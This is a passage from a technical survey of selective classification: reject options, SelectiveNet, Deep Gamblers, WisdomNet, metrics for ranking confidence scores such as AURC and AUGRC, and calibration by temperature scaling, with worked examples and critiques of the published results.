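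With a minimum coverage of 90%, the system must also answer 100 of the doubtful inputs. It may pick them at random, since all are equally risky. The expected errors rise to 46 in 900 answers, or 5.1%. If an error is a loss of 100, each doubtful answer has an expected loss of 30, so the operator is treating a refusal as a loss of at least 30. A team that can review only 100 cases in 1,000 may have no choice, but the calculation quantifies the loss from having too few reviewers.

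Chow's threshold depends only on the two costs, so it stays the same if difficult cases become more common. The thresholds for the two targets depend on the mix of inputs, so the operator has to reset them when the mix changes. Even with a stable mix, a threshold chosen on a limited sample may miss its target on new data, so some methods add statistical guarantees.

Franc and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier formal definition of the coverage version. The abstract of Chow's 1957 paper already describes nearly the same problem, which is to find the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

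The result also holds for a fixed, imperfect classifier. Any score that ranks inputs by that classifier's true expected loss is enough to build its best rejector. A developer who wants fewer errors at the same coverage has to improve the ranking or the classifier.

### Learning to refuse during training

A network trained to classify every input may spend part of its capacity on inputs that the system will later refuse. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compare this to an exam with one question on each of ten course topics, where students may choose five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics has an advantage over one who studies all ten. Their network learns which inputs to answer and how to classify them at the same time. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes SelectiveNet as the first deliberate change of network architecture for selective classification,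 but learned rejectors are older. In an early report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson compared a threshold on the winning output with a second network trained to accept or reject the first one's answers.

SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs, called heads. The prediction head f gives the class probabilities. The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers when it exceeds 0.5. An auxiliary head h also predicts the class, but only during training. With the settings that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, the loss for a target coverage c is

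loss = ½ × [selective risk + 32 × max(0, c − coverage)²] + ½ × (average loss of h)

Here coverage is the average of g over the training examples, and selective risk is the average loss of f with each example weighted by g. The squared term penalizes coverage below the target, because otherwise the network could make the risk very small by refusing nearly everything. The auxiliary head has to classify every training example. Without this head, the network would concentrate on a share c of the examples before it had learned useful features, and would tend to pick the wrong ones.

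Geifman and El-Yaniv compared SelectiveNet with an MSP threshold on an ordinary network of the same basic design. Besides CIFAR-10, they used house-number digits (SVHN) and photographs of cats and dogs:

| Dataset | Coverage | Selective risk, SelectiveNet | Selective risk, MSP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% |
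| SVHN | 95% | 1.40% | 1.39% |
| SVHN | 80% | 0.53% | 0.61% |
| Cats and dogs | 95% | 1.62% | 1.91% |
| Cats and dogs | 80% | 0.35% | 0.68% |

The improvement is fairly consistent but small in absolute terms. At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, the classifier makes about 69 errors instead of 84 in 8,000 answers. On SVHN at 95% coverage, there is no improvement.

Neither SelectiveNet nor an MSP threshold reached the intended coverage without adjustment. On CIFAR-10 with a target of 75%, SelectiveNet answered 80% of the test images. With an MSP threshold chosen on the training images, the network answered only 64%, presumably because it was more confident on images it had trained on. Choosing the threshold on separate images fixes this, and those images don't need labels, because coverage is just the share of inputs the system answers.

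Adding an extra "reject" class is simpler than adding a head, but with ordinary cross-entropy training it needs labelled examples, just as the "none of these" class did. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, avoid the problem by changing the loss. For an example whose true class is j, their loss is

loss = −ln(o × pⱼ + r)

where pⱼ is the probability on the true class, r is the probability on the extra class, and o is a payoff that the developer chooses. The formula comes from betting on horses. A gambler stakes part of a sum on the horses and keeps a share r in reserve. The winning horse returns o times the stake on it, the stakes on the others are lost, and the reserve keeps its value. Minimizing the loss makes the gambler's money grow as fast as possible. For m classes the payoff has to lie between 1 and m. Below 1 the best strategy is to keep everything, and above m it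 is to keep nothing.

With two classes and a payoff of 1.5, the best reserve is 3(1 − q) when the likelier class's true probability q is above two-thirds, and 1 otherwise. A gambler who gives the favourite a 95% chance should keep 0.15 in reserve, and one who gives it 80% should keep 0.60. For any number of classes and a payoff of o, betting is worthwhile only when q exceeds 1/o. This is Chow's threshold for a refusal penalty of d = 1 − 1/o, so a payoff of 1.5 corresponds to penalizing a refusal a third as much as an error.

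After training, Liu and colleagues refuse inputs whose reserve is above a threshold chosen on validation data. The same trained network can therefore be used at any coverage. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a different test that accepts an answer when o times the largest class probability exceeds the reserve. In the two-class example, q must be above 0.8 to pass this test.

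Liu and colleagues report strong results at various coverages on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They also tested their method on artificial data with two overlapping clusters of points and a third cluster that appeared only in the test set. Their network refused the third cluster about as readily as points in the overlap, whereas an ordinary network scored by the entropy (the spread) of its class probabilities refused it only after most of the other data. This is weak evidence that the method detects novelty, because the new cluster was centred at (5, −5), on the line where the two training classes, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are equally likely. A good classifier should give the two classes similar probabilities there anyway. A new cluster at (5, 5), far to one side of the line, would have been a harder test.

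Self-adaptive training also uses an extra class, but it changes the training targets during training. For each training example, it keeps a running average of the network's past outputs, starting from the recorded label. If the average for the recorded label falls to 0.3, the loss is lowest when the network gives 0.3 to that label and 0.7 to the extra class. If the network fails to learn an example's label, perhaps because the example is ambiguous or mislabelled, that example gradually comes to train the network to refuse.

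### The rejector or the classifier?

The new loss in these methods trains the classifier as well as the rejector. In the two-class gambling example, the ideal reserve rises steadily as q falls, so refusing by the reserve gives the same order as refusing by the top probability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one can compute the best reserve from the class probabilities without training. They think the main benefit is that the loss leads the network to learn better internal features.

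SelectiveNet's own results also cast some doubt on training for one particular coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained networks for different coverages and then adjusted their thresholds. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had a selective risk of 0.79%, slightly below the 0.86% of the one trained for 80%. Training for the final coverage mattered more when the adjustment was larger. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 90% had a risk of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the one trained for 70%.

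A more direct test is to train a network with SelectiveNet's loss, ignore the selection head and threshold the MSP. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* discusses this combination in connection with work by Feng and colleagues, who attributed the gains of learned rejectors to better-trained classifiers and recommended using the classifier's own scores to decide what to refuse. If they are right, these losses can still help, but a developer should compare the learned rejector with a plain threshold on the same network before relying on the rejector.

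### WisdomNet and the aim of zero errors

Tran and Aygun (2021), in *WisdomNet*, set a more ambitious goal, a classifier that makes no errors because it refuses every input it would get wrong. (The paper reappeared as a preprint in 2026, but the work dates from 2021.) The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies and relabel them all as "reject".
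3. Add one output for "reject", with its weights set to zero.
4. Continue training on the relabelled examples only, letting all the weights change.

Tran and Aygun report zero errors among the answered test inputs in every one of their experiments. Some of the counts below follow from their printed percentages:

| Task | Test inputs | Errors before | Refused | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 57 | 1 | about 6 | 90% |
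| Ionosphere radar signals | 81 | 3 | 11 | 86% |
| Cats and dogs | 400 | 10 | 26 | 94% |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 1,991 | 11 | 84 | 96% |
| Digits 0 to 4 | 5,139 | about 15 | about 504 | 90% |

The original network classified most of the refused inputs correctly. For the digits 4 and 9, it was right on at least 73 of the 84 refused inputs. Tran and Aygun suggest that some of those right answers were lucky, but they did not test this. They also conclude that refusals stayed under 10%, but the rate on the radar data was 13.6%.

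The method depends heavily on the original network. On a banknote dataset, the refusal rate rose to up to 50% when that network's accuracy was below 91%. The method also works less well with more than two classes. With a single reject output, it refused over half of the digits 0 to 4. The result in the table required a separate reject output for each class. Tran and Aygun say the refusal rate for all ten digits was much higher, but they don't give a number.

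A system that makes no errors on a small test set may still have a nonzero error rate. On the radar data, the system answered 70 inputs, all correctly. A system with a true error rate of 4.2% would have a 5% chance of doing the same, and the original network's error rate was only 3.7%, so this result is weak evidence that refusing reduced errors. The test with 4 and 9 provides better evidence because the system answered 1,907 digits without error, which by the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.16% on its error rate.

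The choice of when to stop training is a more serious weakness. Every example in the last training step has the label "reject", so nothing in the loss penalizes the network for refusing everything. Tran and Aygun acknowledge that it may do so if training continues indefinitely, and they leave how to choose a stopping point to future work. If they chose their own stopping point by looking at the test results, the zeros partly reflect that choice.

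They also reject the obvious alternative, a threshold on the network's probabilities, arguing that some errors have probabilities above 0.95 and that catching them would require too many refusals. They give no figures for this. Any score can reach zero errors on a test set if the threshold is just above the highest-scoring error, so the useful comparison is how many inputs each method still answers at that point.

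Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 1 is optimal only if refusals are free. At the earlier costs of 100 per error and 5 per review, refusing 84 digits costs 420 and avoids 11 errors that would have cost 1,100. For the digits 0 to 4, about 504 refusals cost roughly 2,500 and avoid errors that would have cost about 1,500, so letting the original network answer everything would have been cheaper.

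## How can one tell whether a score tracks error?

To test a score, a developer runs the classifier on labelled data and checks whether wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Several measures summarize this comparison as a single number, and they can rank the same two scores differently.

### Calibration error

With the predictions sorted into bins by confidence, the formula for the expected calibration error (ECE) is

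ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, and Σ means the sum over all bins. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.97 and are right 94% of the time. The other 400 have an average confidence of 0.80 and are right 70% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.058.

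A score can be miscalibrated even if its ECE is zero, because opposite mismatches can cancel within a bin. Suppose half the predictions in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 have a confidence of 0.92 and are right 98% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 92% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Yet the predictions with the higher score are wrong four times as often. Narrower bins would reveal this, but each would contain fewer predictions, making its accuracy less certain.

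A perfectly calibrated score may be unable to distinguish any errors from correct predictions, as the earlier example of a constant score showed. A developer can also change a score's calibration without affecting its ranking by replacing the score s with φ(s), where φ is any strictly increasing function.

1. If s(a) > s(b) for two predictions a and b, then φ(s(a)) > φ(s(b)), by the definition of "strictly increasing". If s(a) = s(b), the new scores are equal too. The order is therefore the same as before.
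2. It follows that s(x) ≥ τ exactly when φ(s(x)) ≥ φ(τ). A threshold of φ(τ) on the new score accepts the same inputs as a threshold of τ on the old one.
3. Coverage and selective risk depend only on which inputs the system answers, so the system can reach the same combinations of the two as before.

For instance, if a model with 90% accuracy gives every prediction a score of 0.90, squaring the scores changes them to 0.81 and raises the ECE from 0 to 0.09, but they remain just as useless for finding errors. The proof needs the word "strictly" because rounding every score to one decimal place never reverses the order of two predictions, but it creates ties, and a threshold can't separate tied predictions.

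### Ten predictions with two errors

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets two wrong. If rank 1 is the most confident prediction, the errors are at ranks 2 and 9 under score A, and at ranks 5 and 6 under score B.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for errors is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Eight right predictions and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. With score A, one right prediction ranks above the first error and seven rank above the second, so the AUROC is 8/16, or 0.50, which is no better than chance. With score B, four right predictions rank above each error, which gives the same AUROC.

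The AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. The system first answers only the top-ranked input, then the top two, and so on:

| Inputs answered | Selective risk, score A | Selective risk, score B | Selective risk, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
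| 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average (AURC) | 0.214 | 0.149 | 0.031 |

A perfect ranking still has an AURC above zero, because at high coverage the system has to answer the two inputs it gets wrong. The excess AURC, or E-AURC, subtracts this unavoidable part. It is 0.183 for score A and 0.118 for score B.

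Score B has the better AURC, but which score is more useful depends on how much selective risk the operator will accept. With a limit of 10%, the system can answer four inputs using score B but only one using score A. With a limit of 15%, it can answer eight using score A but still only four using score B.

### The objection to AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to averaging the selective risk over coverages. They propose instead averaging what they call the generalized risk, the share of all inputs that the system answers incorrectly. This average is the AUGRC (area under the generalized risk-coverage curve).

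With score A, the system makes one such error when it answers between two and eight inputs, and two errors when it answers nine or ten. The AUGRC is (7 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2)/10 = 0.11. With score B, it makes one error when it answers five inputs and two errors when it answers six or more, so the AUGRC is also (0.1 + 5 × 0.2)/10 = 0.11. A perfect ranking would have an AUGRC of 0.03.

At any given coverage, the generalized risk is the selective risk multiplied by the coverage, so both rank any two systems in the same order. Their averages differ only in how much weight each coverage gets. Traub and colleagues still recommend the selective risk once an operator has fixed a threshold, because a patient needs to know that number for an accepted prediction.

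The difference in weighting is large. Among N predictions, an error at rank t adds

(1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)

to the AURC and (N − t + 1)/N² to the AUGRC. (The appendix by Traub and colleagues has a minus sign before the 1, but an error at the last rank still counts once.) In the ten-prediction example, moving an error from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.1 to the AURC, while moving one from rank 10 to rank 9 adds only 0.011. Each of these moves adds 0.01 to the AUGRC. In a test set of 10,000 predictions, an error at the very top counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle for the AURC, and twice as much for the AUGRC.

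As a result, a classifier can get a better AURC even though it makes more errors and ranks them worse. Suppose one classifier makes two errors in ten predictions, at ranks 1 and 10, and another makes three, at ranks 4, 5 and 7. The second has lower accuracy (70% against 80%), a lower AUROC (0.48 against 0.50) and a worse AUGRC (0.17 against 0.11), but a better AURC (0.242 against 0.303).

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the reserve from Deep Gamblers with a score from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how spread out the averaged class probabilities are. The Deep Gamblers network was more accurate and its score had a higher AUROC, but the dropout score had the better AURC. A few very confident errors, out of 446 in total, accounted for much of the difference. Traub and colleagues found ambiguous pictures and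 wrong labels behind the most confident errors, so the AURC can partly reflect mistakes in the test set.

They also ranked 13 scores on six image datasets, using a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers reserve rose from eighth place to third, while on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, the order hardly changed. Each measure gave a stable order when they resampled the test data 500 times, so the differences come from the measures, not chance. The choice of measure therefore matters in practice, but these results don't show which measure is right.

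AUGRC has a simple relation to accuracy and AUROC. If a is the accuracy, then for a large test set

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

This is because the AUGRC is the probability that a randomly picked prediction is wrong and passes a threshold set by the score of another randomly picked prediction. The first term covers the case where the prediction that sets the threshold is right. The second term covers the case where both are wrong, in which the other prediction passes half the time. For the ten predictions, the formula gives 0.10, while averaging over ten separate coverages gives 0.11. The average is higher by (1 − a)/(2N), which is negligible for large test sets.

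The formula also shows that AUROC does not account for the classifier's accuracy. A classifier with 99% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 has an AUGRC of 0.002, while one with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95 has an AUGRC of 0.028. The second has the better ranking, but averaged over all coverages it accepts about 14 times as many errors.

### In defence of weighting confident errors

Traub and colleagues require a measure to improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves while the other stays fixed. They measure ranking quality with AUROC, which treats a swap at the top of the ranking the same as a swap at the bottom. Someone who cares mainly about the top can reject AUROC as the measure of ranking quality.

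An operator for whom errors are very harmful will set a high threshold and use only the most confident predictions. Score B is clearly better for that operator than score A, because its four most confident predictions are all correct, while score A has an error at rank 2. Score B has the better AURC, but the two scores have the same AUROC and AUGRC. A very confident error is also the hardest to remove, because the operator would have to reject nearly every prediction to catch it.

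The drawback is that a few examples near the top of the ranking can decide the result, and some of them may be mislabeled. An operator who knows which coverages are realistic can avoid most of this problem by checking the labels of the most confident errors, then comparing selective risks at those coverages. Traub and colleagues suggest something similar, an AUGRC averaged only over the relevant range of coverages. For general comparisons of methods, before anyone has chosen a threshold, AUGRC seems the better default because a handful of images affects it less.

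### Why a ranking falls short

These measures show how good a ranking is, but not what is wrong with it. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, try to separate the causes of the shortfall. They start with the gap at each coverage c, which is the selective accuracy under a perfect ranking minus the actual selective accuracy. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, a perfect ranking gives a selective accuracy of 1 up to a coverage of a, and a/c beyond it. For score A at 90% coverage, the best possible accuracy is 0.89 and the actual accuracy is 0.78, so the gap is 0.11. The average gap over all coverages is the E-AURC.

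They propose that the gap is at most the sum of five terms, which they define for two classes, 0 and 1:

- Label noise is the average chance, over the answered inputs, that even the best possible classifier would be wrong.
- Model limits are meant to capture how much worse the actual classifier is than the best possible one. The formula takes the average difference between the chance that the classifier is right and the chance that the true class is 1.
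- Ranking error compares two groups of the same size, the inputs with the best chance of a right answer and the inputs that the system actually answers. It is the difference between their average chances.
- Sampling error comes from testing on only n inputs. It is a constant times √(ln(1/δ)/n), where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.
- The remainder includes distribution shift, incomplete training, noise in choosing the threshold, and ties between scores.

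The central theorem, which covers the first three terms, does not hold as stated. Suppose every input has a 40% chance of belonging to class 1, and the classifier always predicts class 1. Its accuracy is 40% at every coverage. At 40% coverage, a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy, so the gap is 0.6. The label noise is 0.4, since the best classifier would always predict class 0 and be wrong 40% of the time. The model-limits term is zero because the classifier's chance of being right and the chance of class 1 are both 0.4, and the ranking error is zero because all inputs are equally risky. The three terms add up to 0.4, which is less than the gap of 0.6.

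The mistake is in the model-limits term. When the classifier answers 1, the two chances in the formula are the same by definition, so the term is zero however bad the answer is. When the classifier correctly answers 0 for an input with a 5% chance of class 1, the term is 0.90, even though no classifier could do better. The proof introduces the term as the average difference between a prediction's chance of being right and whether it is right, but that average is always zero.

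The published formula is wrong, but the general idea holds if the model-limits term is the best classifier's chance of being right minus the actual classifier's chance. In the example, this term is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which brings the total to 0.6. If label noise and model limits are also averages over the inputs that the best ranking would answer, the three terms add up exactly to the selective risk. The selective risk equals the gap at any coverage up to the classifier's overall accuracy and exceeds the gap at higher coverage.

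The proof supports the ranking term as defined. The formula for sampling error has the right form at a fixed coverage, but no single constant makes it hold at all coverages, because lower coverage leaves fewer answers on which to measure selective accuracy. At 1% coverage, a test on 10,000 inputs leaves only about 100. Rabanser and Papernot add the remainder term to the bound without deriving it, so it amounts to a list of further causes.

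### Testing the causes

Rabanser and Papernot fitted models of increasing flexibility to an artificial dataset with two interlocking crescents of points, and the more flexible models came closer to a perfect ranking. They also compared three image networks on CIFAR-100, using the MSP as the score. The E-AURC was 0.086 for a small convolutional network, 0.033 for ResNet-18 and 0.031 for the larger WideResNet-50.

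Some of this improvement would occur even if the ranking got no better, because E-AURC depends on accuracy. Traub and colleagues point out that subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking does not remove this dependence. For a large test set at accuracy a, a random score has an AURC of 1 − a, and a perfect ranking has an AURC of 1 − a + a × ln a. The E-AURC of the random score is therefore −a × ln a. It falls from 0.18 to 0.05 as accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, although the score is useless in both cases.

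The correction makes a big difference for another of their experiments. They tested two sizes of Gemma 3, a language model from Google, on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the first answer token as the score. ARC-Challenge is a set of science questions, and MMLU covers many academic subjects. The last column below follows from the accuracies:

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC of a random score |
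|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 |

Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap, but the larger model's score is no better at detecting errors when E-AURC is measured as a share of its random value, even though the model makes fewer of them. That share is about 35% for both models on ARC-Challenge, and on MMLU it is 35% for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one.

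To test the effect of label noise, the researchers made the two crescents overlap more, which lowered selective accuracy. Among CIFAR images labeled by several people, accuracy was also lower on those with the most disagreement. With the smaller Gemma model, the E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Only the crescent experiment isolates label noise, because the researchers controlled the overlap. Images and questions that people disagree about may also be harder for the model to learn.

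For ranking error, they compared the MSP with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of five separately trained networks. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's doctoral thesis, has the results for CIFAR-100:

| Network | Method | E-AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | MSP | 0.086 | 0.142 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 |
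| | Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 |
| | Ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | MSP | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| | Ensemble | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | MSP | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| | Ensemble | 0.026 | 0.030 |

The small network gives the clearest evidence that better calibration does not always improve the ranking. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the network's calibration error but left the E-AURC almost unchanged. The ensemble reduced the E-AURC by about a quarter. Averaging several networks usually raises accuracy too, so part of that reduction may come from fewer errors rather than a better ranking.

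Some calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with one value, which improves calibration but creates large groups of ties. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective classification, although in the same paper they list it among the methods that preserve the order of scores.

They also describe a direct way to check whether a ranking could be better. A developer trains a small extra network on the classifier's internal features to predict which answers are wrong. If it predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence does not reflect. On CIFAR-100, the extra network's advantage over the MSP grew considerably during training, but it stayed close to its starting level for self-adaptive training and for the ensemble. On StanfordCars, a set of photographs of 196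 car models, the advantage grew little only for the ensemble. These results are changes since the first round of training, so a change near zero does not show that the extra network had no advantage.

None of the experiments isolates sampling error, but an operator can estimate its effect on coverage. If the operator chooses a threshold that gives coverage c on m inputs, the actual coverage typically differs from c by about √(c(1 − c)/m). For 80% coverage and 1,000 inputs, this is 1.3 percentage points.

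In a test of distribution shift, a CIFAR-10 classifier's E-AURC rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 on images with the strongest artificial corruption. E-AURC also rose on a cancer-detection task when the test images came from a different hospital. Since corruption lowers accuracy, E-AURC would tend to rise even if the score remained equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reporting accuracy and AUROC alongside E-AURC would help to distinguish the effect of lower accuracy from that of a less informative score.

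### Grades for a whole model

ECE, AUROC and the risk-coverage measures evaluate a score over many predictions. Other measures, such as the trust metrics that Wong and colleagues proposed in 2020, evaluate the network as a whole. These measures can help a buyer choose between two networks but, like accuracy, they can't show whether to accept a particular prediction.

The formula for a whole-model grade also needs care, because some formulas reward overconfidence. Suppose a rule credits each right answer with its confidence q and each wrong answer with 1 − q, then averages the credits. A network with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.90 on every answer would get a grade of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the same network had a confidence of 1.0 on every answer, it would be overconfident, but its grade would rise to 0.90.

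Squared errors avoid this problem. The Brier score for confidence is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The score is 0.09 for the network with a confidence of 0.90 and 0.10 for the overconfident version. But Traub and colleagues consider the Brier score unsuitable for comparing selective classifiers, because it mixes calibration with ranking and applies only to scores that are probabilities. A developer could not use it to evaluate a score such as the distance from an input to the nearest training example.

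## What do the network's own probabilities reveal about its errors?

The trustworthiness scores that need the least computation use only the logits that a network has already computed for its answer. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is one of several such scores. A developer can also rescale the logits, or combine the outputs of several runs, which takes more computing time.

### Five scores from one set of logits

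Let z₁ to zₙ be the logits for n classes, p₁ to pₙ the softmax probabilities, and a and b the largest and second-largest logits. The table applies five common scores to the earlier logits for cat, chicken and dog:

| Score | Formula | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Logits (-8, -9, -10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest pⱼ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Margin | a − b | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy | −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Maximum logit | a | 2 | -8 |
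| Energy score | ln Σ exp(zⱼ) | 2.41 | -7.59 |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes. For n classes, it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln n, which is 1.10 for three classes. High entropy means doubt, so developers use its negative as the score. The energy score, given by the formula in the table, is likewise the negative of the energy.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), margin and entropy depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them. The maximum logit and the energy score keep the overall logit level, which softmax discards. Researchers proposed both scores mainly for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, where that level may carry information.

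With two classes, the MSP, margin and entropy always rank predictions in the same order, because each depends only on the gap between the two logits. With three or more, they can disagree. For example, the MSP and entropy rank an output of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) above one of (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), but the margin ranks the second higher because its top two probabilities are further apart. If the probabilities are correct, the MSP is the chance that the answer is right, so another score can rank predictions better only if the probabilities are wrong.

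*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compared all five scores on four convolutional networks and four image datasets. The pretrained networks were kept fixed, and only a new final layer was trained for each dataset. The mean AUROC for detecting errors over 48 runs was 0.876 for the MSP, 0.874 for the margin, 0.870 for the entropy, 0.804 for the maximum logit and 0.784 for the energy score.

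Kalita and Singh attribute the weak result for energy to the scale of the logits, which a briefly trained final layer leaves uncalibrated. The formula itself is also poorly suited to finding ambiguous inputs. The energy score equals the maximum logit minus ln(MSP), so for a given maximum logit it is higher when the MSP is lower. For example, it ranks a tie between two classes, with logits (4, 4, 0), above a clear winner, with logits (4, 0, 0). The tie has an energy score of 4.70 and an MSP of 0.50, compared with 4.04 and 0.96 for the clear winner.

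### The MSP as a baseline

Engineers were putting thresholds on a network's winning output well before deep learning, as in Garris and Wilson's work on character recognition. The MSP's role as the standard baseline goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained ordinary classifiers for images and text, split the test answers into right and wrong ones, and measured how well the MSP separated the two groups:

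| Task | Error rate | AUROC for errors | Average MSP of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

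When errors are rare, an AUROC of 0.93 can give too favorable an impression of how well MSP finds them. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which was 43% for CIFAR-10. If a reviewer checks the answers in order, starting with the lowest MSP, this area is roughly the share of checked answers that are wrong, averaged over the points at which the reviewer finds an error. The result is far above the 5% that a random order would give, but more than half of the reviewer's checks would still go to correct answers.

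The last column of the table doesn't by itself show that the MSP is misleading when read as a probability, though Hendrycks and Gimpel take it as a sign of this. The earlier classifier that scored every prediction at 0.95 was perfectly calibrated, yet its errors also had an average score of 0.95. Detecting overconfidence requires comparing confidence with accuracy over all the answers.

They also used the MSP to separate test inputs from other kinds of input. The AUROC ranged from 0.99 for digits against random noise down to 0.61 for newspaper text against blog posts. The blog posts were closer in style to the training data, so they were harder to detect.

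### Temperature scaling

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared confidence with accuracy on a wide range of networks. On CIFAR-100, a small network of a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.85%. A much more accurate 110-layer residual network had an ECE of 16.53%, because its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Greater depth and width, batch normalization (a step that rescales the signals inside a network) and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) all went with worse calibration, although Guo and colleagues do not claim that they caused it. While one network trained, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% as its loss on the same images rose. Soudry and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

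Their remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

MSP at temperature T = largest value of softmax(z₁/T, …, zₙ/T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the MSP, and a temperature below 1 raises it. For the logits (2, 1, 0), the MSP falls from 0.67 at T = 1 to 0.51 at T = 2. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network predicts the same class and its accuracy does not change.

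The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples that the network did not train on. Mattei and Loureiro show that at this temperature the average loss equals the average entropy of the rescaled probabilities, which is the loss one would expect if those probabilities were true. They also show that exactly one temperature is best as long as the network gets at least one of the examples wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, which pushes every MSP towards 1. A network can get every example in a small set right by luck, and the method then makes overconfidence worse. A simple safeguard is to keep T at 1 or above.

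A developer who has only the probabilities and not the logits can still use the method. Raising each probability to the power 1/T, then dividing each new value by their sum, gives the same result.

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a statistical test for two-class predictions that Cox published in 1958. Guo and colleagues compared it with several more flexible methods. One of them, matrix scaling, replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant:

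| Network and data | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 9.19% | 1.85% | 21.13% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 6.28% | 1.99% | did not converge |
| Text network, newsgroup posts | 8.02% | 4.11% | 9.10% |
| Text network, Reuters news | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.58% |

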